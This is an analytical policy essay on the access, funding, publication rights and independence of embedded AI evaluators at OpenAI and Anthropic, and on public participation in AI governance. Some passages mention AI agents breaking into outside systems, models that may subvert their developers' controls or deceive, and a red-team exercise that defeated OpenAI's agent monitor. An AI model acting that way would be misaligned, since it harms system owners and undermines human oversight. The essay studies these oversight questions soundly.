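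| METR at OpenAI | – | Intermediate versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one very large training run | – | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; selected evaluations, transcripts and safety documents | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Released models only; OpenAI can request redactions |
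| Goodfire at OpenAI | – | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Will publish some findings |

OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the four groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seemed free to speak to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. METR had said in October that independent researchers should ideally have nearly the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed, Mother Jones reports.

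OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also pointed out that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Standards are indeed lacking, which explains why the four sets of terms differ. But Altman himself had set a standard in September, and Anthropic came close to meeting it, for one evaluator, a month before OpenAI's announcement. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's promise, which is much harder to keep than the Accord's pledge.

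An assessment based on limited access can still be useful. Apollo Research, for example, will examine four claims about OpenAI's models, including that the models have not tried to subvert their developers' controls during internal use. OpenAI and Apollo agree in advance which models and periods Apollo will examine, so the study would not cover an attempt by another model or in another period. If Apollo finds no attempts, readers will learn something about the agreed sample, but they will need to know who chose it and why before they can apply the result to the company as a whole.

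METR's experience with Anthropic suggests that evaluators need not soften their reviews for fear of exclusion. METR published its critical *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* in May, and five months later Anthropic gave it the widest access of any evaluator. But this is only one case, and METR is unusually hard to drop because journalists and legislators know its name and would ask why it had gone. A less prominent group that wrote an equally critical review might not hear from the company again.

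More overlap between evaluators would help catch overly lenient assessments. OpenAI has given its four evaluators largely separate jobs. If Transluce were too kind about the tests that OpenAI runs after training, the other three might not have the material to contradict it. Two groups with equal access to the same material could check each other, and each would know that the other might publish a harsher report. Developers can fairly object that this doubles the work for their staff and the number of people who might leak. They could limit both by duplicating only the assessment that matters most to a release decision.

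### Who pays

METR does not accept payment from developers for its evaluations and relies on donors instead. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Donors can have preferences about what an evaluator studies, even if they have no stake in a particular developer's results. METR has also accepted computing credits and non-public access from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. Credits are worth as much as cash to a group that would otherwise have to buy the computing. With $71 million, METR could probably replace the credits, but it could not buy access to an unreleased model, so its dependence on developers for access is the larger problem.

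Transluce is not taking payment from OpenAI for its pilot either, although OpenAI covers the computing and provides devices and temporary workspace. Other evaluators do get paid. According to a summary of OpenAI's general policy on outside testing by the marketing firm Stan Ventures, OpenAI pays evaluators or subsidises their computing, and never ties payment to the result. Under this policy, as under SB 813's similar rule on fees, an evaluator still hopes to be hired again.

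Two of the new partners have larger commercial interests. In December 2025, Accenture announced a partnership with Anthropic to train about 30,000 of its staff on Claude so they could help clients adopt it. A damaging report on Claude would therefore hurt Accenture's business. Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict of interest as Enron's auditor. In 2000, it earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for the company. Congress responded by barring auditors from selling most consulting services to the publicly traded companies they audit, but no comparable rule covers Accenture and Anthropic.

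Goodfire develops tools for examining what happens inside a model. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The possibility of a sale at that price could give Goodfire's owners a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, although the refusal suggests that the company is not desperate to please. Mowshowitz also thinks that Goodfire's engagement looks a lot like contract work.

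### The lesson of the bond-rating agencies

Bond-rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors paid for the ratings until the early 1970s, when the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds before and after Standard & Poor's switched. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The comparison is persuasive because only the source of the money had changed.

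Moody's eventually downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities to which it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash. One reason was that the agencies' models assumed house prices would not fall across the entire country at once, a mistake also made by many investors who paid for their own research. Payment by issuers also contributed, because a bank could show a planned security to several agencies and hire whichever offered the best rating. An agency with stricter models therefore risked losing the business.

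This comparison fits paid verifiers much better than it fits METR. A developer could sound out several of the verifiers that California designates under SB 813 and hire the most accommodating one, and the public would never hear about the others. To prevent this, the state could require verifiers to report every preliminary assessment, including those for developers that then hired a different verifier.

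In 2010, the United States Senate voted for a stronger remedy for rating agencies: a board that would assign an agency to each new structured security instead of letting the banks choose. The final Dodd–Frank Act replaced the board with a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never set up an assignment system. California's proposal to have officials assign evaluators to developers may meet similar opposition, since it would also take that choice away from the companies.

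### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) offers better evidence on how auditors are assigned, from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit an environmental audit every year. The factories chose and paid their auditors, who measured air and waste water emissions and sent the readings to the state regulator.

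Working with the regulator, the researchers took 473 factories in and around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put 233 of them under new rules for two years, from 2009. The other 240 went on hiring auditors as before. The new rules changed several things together:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, set high enough to cover a proper audit.
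- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of the factories soon after the auditor's visit and repeated some of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the engineers' readings.

The researchers also had the engineers repeat measurements at factories under the old rules to check how honest ordinary audits were. Auditors hired by the factories reported that 7 per cent of the factories exceeded the legal limit for particles from boiler chimneys, but 59 per cent actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that some auditors had not measured anything.

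Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and these firms reported more truthfully where the pool paid them than where the factory did. This makes it hard to attribute the result to the new system attracting more honest people.

A separate survey after the audits found that factories under the new rules had also reduced their emissions, by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others. (A standard deviation measures how much factories typically differ from one another, so this is a modest change for the average factory.) Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an honest report. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment for its audit system in 2015.

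The repeated measurements made lying risky. If an auditor invents five readings and engineers recheck one reading in five at random, the chance that they recheck at least one invented reading is 67 per cent (1 − 0.8⁵). With ten invented readings, the chance is 89 per cent. Rechecking a small part of the work can therefore deter a good deal of fraud, as long as the auditor can't predict which part.

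Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Random assignment may have had little effect without the rechecks. The higher fee may also have mattered, since honest measurement costs more than making up results. An AI policy that copied only the pool would rely on a part of the package that nobody had tested alone.

Frontier AI evaluations are also harder to recheck than measurements of a boiler chimney. An engineer can measure the same chimney a few weeks later and compare the two numbers. A second evaluator can likewise rerun a benchmark on a stored version of a model or reread a random sample of transcripts, but much of METR's work is judgment, on which two honest experts may disagree. Rechecks would catch evaluators who skipped tests, but far fewer of those who ran every test and then drew an overly favorable conclusion.

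Random assignment also needs many auditors who can do the same job, and only a handful of groups can examine a frontier model in depth. If there were five qualified evaluators and four developers, a developer could learn to please all five. An official could still wait until shortly before each assessment to choose which evaluator does it.

The fall in pollution depended on the regulator as well as the auditors. Gujarat's regulator could fine factories, cut off their water and electricity, or close them, so a truthful report could lead to serious penalties for a dirty factory. An American developer that receives a bad report faces embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit. Until a regulator can act on evaluators' reports, better incentives for evaluators might therefore give the public more accurate reports without making the models much safer.

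### Pools and insurers

A levy on developers could finance a pool like Gujarat's. Bank supervision shows one way this could go wrong. American banks pay fees to the agency that supervises them, and before 2008 some could change agencies by changing the type of licence they held. This helps explain the Office of Thrift Supervision's leniency toward IndyMac. A pool for AI would need a single administrator that developers couldn't leave. The administrator would also have to be independent, because whoever sets its budget could cut a troublesome evaluator's funding.

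Insurers offer an alternative to hired verifiers. The law would require a developer to carry insurance against the harm its models cause. The insurer would inspect the company, charge a higher premium or refuse cover if safety was poor, and pay the victims if something went wrong. An insurer loses money if it judges a company too generously, whereas a hired verifier can keep its client happy by doing so. One precedent is the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866 when boilers often exploded, which insured boilers and sent its own engineers to inspect them.

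Unlike boiler explosions, the AI disasters that worry people most are too rare for insurers to learn from experience, and a single one could bankrupt the insurance industry. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of an accident that would do $100 billion of damage, and the policy pays at most $1 billion. The insurer's expected loss is $10 million, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on preventing the accident, although prevention would be worth $1 billion to the public. An insurer also cares only about harm for which a court would make the developer pay, which would exclude harm to some victims abroad and perhaps a loss of control that harmed nobody this time.

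Insurers may not want the job either. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Insurers might do well with frequent, limited harms, such as agents that damage a customer's data. But the state would have to provide most of the cover for catastrophes, and it would then need its own inspectors.

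### Permission to publish

METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how weak an evaluator's legal position can be. Under a standard nondisclosure agreement, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post about the model. The two sides informally understood that the review was only for confidential material, although it is odd that communications staff took part, since they specialize in the company's image rather than its trade secrets. METR says the review changed no conclusion and softened nothing, but OpenAI could lawfully have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

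Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish, though a person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open. METR can now publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and that METR can publicly object to a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

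As written, these are the best publication terms any evaluator has obtained from a frontier developer. METR's November assessment of Anthropic's research speed did not test them, because that project ran under a separate agreement with a much wider redaction right. Anthropic regards details of training and computing power as trade secrets, and METR often needs those details, so the first report from the embedded team will show whether the "narrow" redaction right is narrow in practice.

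OpenAI keeps more control because it can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, although Transluce can say publicly if the removals seriously affected its conclusions. Transluce will also report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, which should make the limits on its access fairly easy to see.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is more worrying. Transluce will examine at least one such model, and some of the models in the attack on Hugging Face were unreleased. If Transluce found that an internal model was dangerously deceptive, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full findings. The public would not find out unless OpenAI chose to disclose it. The committee can delay a model's release, but that would not address the danger from a model already in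 use inside the company.

Apollo has accepted a rule that limits which statements it can publish. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning about a model, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI attests to it (formally confirms it) or Apollo can establish it independently, such as from records. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

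The rule puts the company in charge of confirming evidence against itself. It has the most effect on decisions that left no written trace, which are the hardest for an outsider to reconstruct. There is a reasonable case for it, because employees can be mistaken or have grudges, and an evaluator shouldn't print gossip as fact. But a right of reply would deal with mistaken employees just as well. Apollo could publish what it had heard without naming the source, and print OpenAI's denial beside it.

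Common standards could keep developers from picking whichever evaluator asks for least. Transluce will describe the conditions of its pilot using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum on minimum operating conditions. If others do the same, readers can compare engagements. METR made its own proposal the day before Anthropic let its team in. According to NDTV, METR asked developers to allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access.

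Such standards have no legal force, so they depend on evaluators refusing to work on weaker terms. METR has donors and can afford to refuse, but a firm that has to pay salaries without donations may not be able to. A developer needs only one capable firm to accept weaker terms to get its independent assessment. A law that counted only assessments meeting the standards would remove the temptation to accept such terms.

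### People on both sides

OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's embedded team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Any company would screen people who will see its most sensitive systems, but the confidentiality criterion could also exclude a researcher who has criticised the company from inside knowledge. Evaluators could publish the number of people a developer rejected, which would expose any pattern without embarrassing anyone.

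Employees often know what evaluators should look for, and Von Arx told NPR that they help evaluators find their blind spots. Apollo may suggest interviewees, but OpenAI decides, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo must also send any follow-up on confidential matters through the company, as Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which makes it risky for employees to share information that could embarrass the company.

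Three dismissals had already made OpenAI's staff think about this. In early October 2026, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who had worked on safety, said publicly that OpenAI had fired them the week before. Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during that investigation. He wrote that the company told him orally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI told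 him in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

OpenAI rejects this. It says a thorough investigation found that all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it discovered a "significant breach of trust" beyond what their letter to its safety committees describes. In the statement, quoted at length in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI also says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The company did not say what information was involved or who received it.

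The two accounts are partly compatible. OpenAI may have sincerely regarded something the researchers told METR as a breach, while the researchers may have sincerely regarded it as part of their work. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the letter says that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Without the messages, outsiders cannot judge whether he removed enough.

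Much of the harm to evaluators is the same whether OpenAI or the three dismissed employees are right. OpenAI staff who read about the dismissals know that contact with METR can get them fired, but not which kind of contact. The three warned in their letter of a chilling effect on former colleagues. They are not neutral, but one would expect a serious penalty for an unspecified offence to have that effect. OpenAI could reduce the harm by publishing a rule on what employees may tell an evaluator and protecting anyone who follows it. Anthropic has taken a first step by instructing its staff to treat METR's team much like colleagues.

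The law gives little protection to staff who speak to outside evaluators. California's SB 53 forbids large developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or people with the relevant authority inside the company. It does not cover reports to private evaluators. The legislature could extend the protection to reports made to evaluators that the state designates or licenses.

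Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR, but so far it has not. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, tried to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. They found several new weaknesses. METR was also among the four evaluators in November. Korbak was not reassured, and called Altman's promise of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly.

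### Resident bank examiners

Anthropic defends embedded evaluators by comparing them with resident bank examiners, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the two main supervisors of America's largest banks, assign teams of examiners to particular banks, often with desks on the premises. These examiners read internal risk reports and board papers, inspect loan files, and question managers and risk staff throughout the year. They can notice changes, such as a trading desk doubling its bets since last month, that an outside analyst reading the published accounts a few times a year could miss.

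Bank examiners are in a stronger position than METR in most respects. A bank can't refuse them entry, choose which employees they meet or end the arrangement, and they can order it to change its practices. METR's access to Anthropic depends on the company's agreement. But METR can publish what it finds, while most of what bank examiners find stays secret.

The size of an evaluation team also matters. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier lab and will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He has a point, but a large team doesn't guarantee a good audit. In 2012 The New York Times counted about 110 federal examiners inside JPMorgan Chase, and none of them worked in the unit that had just lost billions of dollars on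 complicated trades. A small team that can choose where to look may find more than a large one that can't, so METR's freedom to set its own priorities at Anthropic is as important as the size of its team.

Before the crash of 2008, examiners had worked inside the largest banks for years without stopping them from taking ruinous risks. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why. His *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) drew on interviews, mostly with the New York Fed's own staff, and described supervisors who deferred too much to the banks and were reluctant to speak up.

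Beim's report is candid, because the institution was criticising itself, but it can't separate the effect of working inside a bank from other causes of examiners' timidity. Beim also found that staff feared contradicting their superiors and that decisions needed wide agreement inside the Federal Reserve, which would have made examiners timid wherever they worked. Kwak's story of the examiner who told a bank executive that he was "one of you" suggests that daily contact plays some part. Nobody has used random assignment to compare resident examiners with similar ones based elsewhere, though the Gujarat researchers used it to study auditors.

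There is firmer evidence that it matters who examines a bank. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) studied American banks that state and federal examiners took turns examining on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners lowered a bank's safety rating about twice as often as state examiners did. Since both groups examined the same banks, the difference came from the examiners. These were mostly smaller banks without resident teams, so the study offers little evidence about the effect of friendships formed on site, but it supports alternating between evaluators. If METR and another group took turns examining Anthropic, and one was regularly harsher about similar models, outsiders would at least know that the difference needed explaining.

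Rotating evaluators sacrifices expertise, because a newcomer may need months to understand how a developer trains its models. Replacing a third of the team each year would keep some of that knowledge while regularly bringing in people who have not yet become friends with the developer's staff.

Senior examiners of a large American bank also face a cooling-off period, which legally bars them from taking a job there for one year after leaving their post. The terms Transluce lists for its pilot contain no such bar. A year is a long time in AI, and few organisations hire people with these skills, so a strict rule could discourage good researchers from becoming evaluators. An evaluation organisation could reduce this problem by paying former staff for part of the year, which METR could afford more easily than most.

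## Who counts as affected, and what a say in decisions amounts to

Rotation and cooling-off periods could make evaluators more independent, but they would still be specialists picked by a developer or an official. Most people affected by a developer's decisions have no part in these arrangements. OpenAI and Anthropic have both experimented with giving the public a say, but it is not obvious who counts as the public or what counts as a say.

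### Communities, organisations and affected parties

An affected party is anyone whose interests a developer's decision touches, whether or not they use its products. Users are one example, since someone who has told ChatGPT about an illness has an interest in who else learns of it. Workers are also affected, including the people a developer pays to rate its models' answers and those whose employers replace them with an agent. The owners of Hugging Face and of the Australian health statistics portal became affected parties when OpenAI's agents broke into their systems. A farmer who has never used a chatbot is affected too, because he could die in an epidemic that someone planned with a model's help.

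A community is a group of people who share a place, an identity or a practice, such as the residents of the southwest Memphis neighbourhoods near xAI's Colossus data centre. A community itself can't sign a letter or go to court, but a civil society organisation can. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, acting for the civil rights organisation NAACP, told xAI that it intended to sue over the gas turbines at the Memphis site.

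In Memphis, the affected parties, the community and the organisations are nearly the same people, but elsewhere these groups often differ. The possible victims of a global catastrophe are affected parties with nothing else in common, so they form no community, and few of them belong to any organisation that works on AI. CeSIA, the French group that criticised the Paris Declaration, is an organisation of specialists that doesn't represent a community. A developer that consults one of these groups may therefore not have heard from the others.

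### Should everyone affected have a say?

Political philosophers call the idea that people should have a say in decisions that affect them the all-affected principle. Applied to the release of a frontier model, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Anyone who makes a decision owes some consideration to everyone whose interests it touches.
2. Decision-makers tend to neglect or misjudge the interests of people who can't speak up.
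3. So everyone whose interests a decision touches should have a say in it.
4. The release of a frontier model touches everyone's interests, because a catastrophe could reach anyone.
5. So everyone should have a say in the release.

The step to the third claim is the most doubtful. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick gives the counterexample of a woman with four suitors. Her choice will change all their lives, but none of them is entitled to a vote on whom she marries. Some decisions belong to one person however much others care about them. A developer might say the same of decisions about its own model, and it would be right about the price of a subscription. But ownership doesn't usually include a right to expose strangers to a risk of death, so the counterexample is much weaker when the danger is serious.

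The fourth claim depends on how dangerous the model is. Someone who thinks the risk of catastrophe is negligible will count customers, competitors and some workers as affected, but not the farmer. So people who disagree about the danger will also disagree about who is entitled to discuss it.

In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Robert Goodin identified a deeper problem with the principle. Who is affected depends on what is decided, which depends on who takes part, so nobody can list the voters without already knowing the result. For example, releasing a model that can plan cyberattacks affects the hospitals that criminals will attack, while withholding it mainly affects the customers who wanted it. Goodin concluded that the only coherent version of the principle includes everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which would give almost everybody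 a say in almost everything.

That is absurdly wide for most decisions, but it changes little for a model whose risks fall on the whole world, since the principle already included everyone. The circularity is a bigger problem for smaller decisions, such as how a chatbot should talk to teenagers about suicide, where it matters a good deal whether the teenagers, their parents or all users count as affected.

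Even if everyone is entitled to a say, we still have to decide how large each person's say should be. If each person had a veto, one objector among eight billion could stop any release. If everyone had an equal vote, people facing a small inconvenience could outvote people facing ruin. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that each person's power should be proportional to their stake. That would suit decisions about a data centre, where the neighbours have the most to lose. But where the danger is death, it would differ little from equal votes, because almost everyone has the same stake in staying alive. Goodin also considered compensating outsiders harmed by a decision instead of giving them votes. Compensation would work for a company whose servers an AI agent had damaged, but it can't help people who have died.

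In practice, eight billion people could only have a say through someone who speaks for them.

### Who may speak for others

Elected leaders have the clearest claim to represent the people affected. The leaders of the democracies that signed September's call for control of frontier AI can claim to speak for their citizens, who can vote them out. But AI policy rarely decides an election, and no government represents the whole world.

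Membership gives an organisation a narrower claim to speak for people. A trade union can speak for its members because they choose its officers and can leave. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition includes labour organisations, but people join a union over pay and conditions, so their membership is weak evidence of what they think of OpenAI's corporate structure.

An expert group such as CeSIA may understand a model's dangers far better than the public does without knowing how much risk the public would accept in exchange for cheaper medicine. Shared experience provides some of the knowledge that experts lack. According to research cited in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), people who suffer a disproportionate share of the harm are well placed to recognise it. A blind user, for example, knows which of a chatbot's answers are useless to blind people, but can't know what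 all blind people want.

Many organisations have none of these and appoint themselves. The political theorist Michael Saward treats representation as a claim that the people concerned can accept or reject. On this view, a self-appointed group can earn its position. But most of the people it claims to speak for will never hear of it, so their silence doesn't show that they accept the claim.

Developers and their allies can therefore object that nobody chose these groups. The usual reply is that the groups only raise questions and leave the decision to others. For example, EyesOnOpenAI asked California's attorney general, an elected official, to revisit his deal with OpenAI. It is reasonable to ask whether the deal protects the charity's mission, regardless of who raises the question.

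The reply fails when an organisation does more than ask questions. A group that negotiates a settlement, or votes on a board as the voice of the public, is deciding for people who never authorised it. Choosing which questions get attention is also a kind of power, a point that AI policy experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues made about the companies. A well-funded group can raise its questions more often than a poor one, and the reply is weaker still if a developer funds the group.

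### Input and checking

How much the objection matters depends on what a tie is for. Some ties give a developer input on what people want, for example by asking the public whether agents should ever practise on real websites. Others are for checking whether the developer did what it said, for example whether OpenAI had really isolated its agents from the internet.

Input into a developer's decisions has to be representative. A developer that hears only from enthusiasts will be misled, however sincere they are. Checking a developer's claims requires access, skill and independence, but the checker doesn't have to represent anyone. One self-appointed critic can prove that a company's statement is false, and a developer that responds with "who elected you?" is wrongly applying the standard for input to checking.

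The confusion can also favour developers. A company that has surveyed a thousand people can say it listens to the public, even if none of them has seen its test results or learned whether it kept its promises.

Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) sets out what is still the best-known scale for grading how much say people have in decisions. Arnstein had worked on citizen participation for the United States government and drew her examples from urban renewal and anti-poverty programmes. She called the two lowest of her eight rungs non-participation, the next three tokenism and the top three citizen power. The last column applies her scale to AI.

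| Rung | What people get | A possible version at a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Seats on a committee that exists to win their support | A public panel that the company uses only in its advertising |
| 2. Therapy | Treatment of their attitudes as the problem | Workshops to cure people of their fear of AI |
| 3. Informing | Facts, with no way to reply | A published safety policy |
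| 4. Consultation | A hearing, with no assurance that it will matter | A survey on how a chatbot should behave |
| 5. Placation | A few seats, while others keep the right to decide | Advisers without a veto |
| 6. Partnership | A negotiated share of decisions | A board split between the company and outsiders |
| 7. Delegated power | The main say over a particular matter, or a veto | A users' board that controls the use of their data |
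| 8. Citizen control | The running of the programme | A cooperative that its members own and govern |

Arnstein admitted that the ladder was a simplification and that real programmes might need 150 rungs. The ladder also measures how much power people have, not how well they use it, so a public with complete control of a model could still release it even if it were dangerous.

### Anthropic's public constitution

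In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran one of the earliest exercises. Anthropic was already training its Claude models with a constitution, a written list of principles that the model uses to judge and improve its own answers. Huang and colleagues wanted to see what would happen if members of the public wrote the list.

The study recruited 1,002 American adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region. It excluded anyone unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The filter was sensible for a question about chatbots, but it removed many people who bear the risks of AI without using it.

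Participants voted on proposed rules and could add their own after 30 votes. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything a constitution couldn't achieve, which left 275. They had supplied 21 example statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's principles.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) cautions that the process involves a kind of majority rule, since the principles most participants chose would govern. The researchers had tried to prevent this. Software sorted participants into two groups by how they voted, one nearly twice as large as the other. Each statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second. If 95 per cent of the larger group and 40 per cent of the smaller one backed a rule, about three quarters of all participants would support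 it, but it would score only 0.38, below the cut-off of about 0.72. This protects a minority large enough to form its own group, but people with a rare disability would probably be scattered across both groups, and others could outvote them in each.

The researchers then reworded the winning statements and trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias than the other model in all nine categories of a standard test and did about as well in mathematics and general knowledge. It also explained the evidence that the moon landing was real when asked whether it was faked, while the model with Anthropic's constitution declined to answer.

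These models were experimental, and the exercise had much less effect on Anthropic's products. In March 2024 the company wrote in its technical document for Claude 3 that it had added one principle from the exercise, on disability rights. In January 2026 it replaced the old list with a much longer constitution that its own staff had written.

Participants could check the early stages unusually well, because the researchers published the votes, the code and the finished constitution. Anyone could recompute which statements had passed. Neither the participants nor the researchers could tell whether the model obeyed the rules, because the researchers had no direct measure of it. A year later *C3AI* (2025), a paper on how to write and test such constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated how far a model trained in this way follows a specific principle.

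### OpenAI's grants and surveys

OpenAI began by offering outside teams ten grants of $100,000, announced in *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), for experiments in deciding democratically how AI systems should behave. Each team had to involve at least 500 people. In the announcement, OpenAI called for strong public oversight of decisions to deploy the most powerful systems, but the grants covered only how models should respond to users, and OpenAI said the results would not bind it, "at least for now".

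OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that nearly 1,000 teams applied and that the winners' main findings were about how hard it is to get democratic input. Opinions often changed, sometimes from one day to the next. Some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and most struggled to reach people with poor internet access. But one team produced guidelines for AI assistants, including one on vaccine information, that each had the support of more than 72 per cent of Democrats, of Republicans and of independents.

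OpenAI published the teams' code but reported no change to any model. It set up a Collective Alignment team to build public input into its systems, which produced its first large result in August 2025. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 English-reading people in 19 countries. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 invented requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible replies to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave.

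People agreed with the Spec about 80 per cent of the time, with most of the disagreement over political, sexual and conspiracy-related content. The figure slightly overstates their agreement with the Spec, because they never read it. OpenAI compared their rankings of replies with those a version of GPT-5 produced by applying the Spec to the same replies. The model had been trained on human preference data, so some of the agreement may have come from that training instead of the Spec.

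OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. In one, an AI model looked for patterns, drafted changes and tested whether they would improve agreement. In the other, a researcher drafted changes and a model judged whether participants' written reasons supported them. Staff then decided which proposals to adopt. OpenAI conceded that so much automation might make the process less legitimate and that it had not shown participants the final proposals.

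OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a technology vendor's summary, gives the wording of one adopted change to the Spec. The Spec had allowed "general" persuasive political content as long as it didn't exploit the characteristics of particular people. The new text allows content for a broad audience on any topic, including a specific politician or party. The change mostly clarified an existing rule.

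OpenAI turned down one bolder request and postponed another. Many participants wanted political content tailored to particular audiences, which OpenAI considered too dangerous on a large scale. A large share also wanted erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI said it needed to do more work on safeguards first. The refusal on political content is easy to defend. Participants had judged single conversations, while mass political targeting would harm voters who weren't in the conversation. Under the all-affected principle, that is a reason not to let users settle the matter alone.

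Participants can compare successive versions of the Spec to see whether the wording changed. They can't see how staff weighed their views against commercial plans, which OpenAI says were also part of the review. A change in the text also doesn't guarantee a change in the model. OpenAI admits in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its models do not yet fully reflect the document. It released a set of tests at the same time, which outsiders can use to look for gaps, although OpenAI chose the test cases.

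Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) followed up the survey with *CoVal*, which published about 15,000 criteria, many in participants' own words, for good answers to 986 requests. Anyone can use the criteria to score a model. In a test with 982 people, a given person preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The scores matched the whole group's combined ranking about 75 per cent of the time. Researchers can therefore measure how far a model departs from what these people wanted. But Hitzig and colleagues stress that the criteria are the participants' views and not OpenAI's, so a low score does not show that OpenAI has broken a promise.

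### Legitimacy without power

These exercises are mostly consultation on Arnstein's ladder. The public came close to delegated power within Anthropic's experiment, since their votes determined most of the constitution, but Anthropic decided what to carry over into its products. In 2026 OpenAI still described public feedback as one source of ideas for a document, with its own staff approving any changes. None of the exercises covered whether a company should release a model or how much risk it should take in testing one.

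Critics argue that this kind of participation makes a company look democratic while leaving its power intact. Fortune (2025) raised a similar doubt about the philanthropic advisers to OpenAI's nonprofit, asking whether they would have a veto or be as "impotent" as Meta's Oversight Board. (That is hard on the Board, whose rulings on individual posts do bind Meta.)

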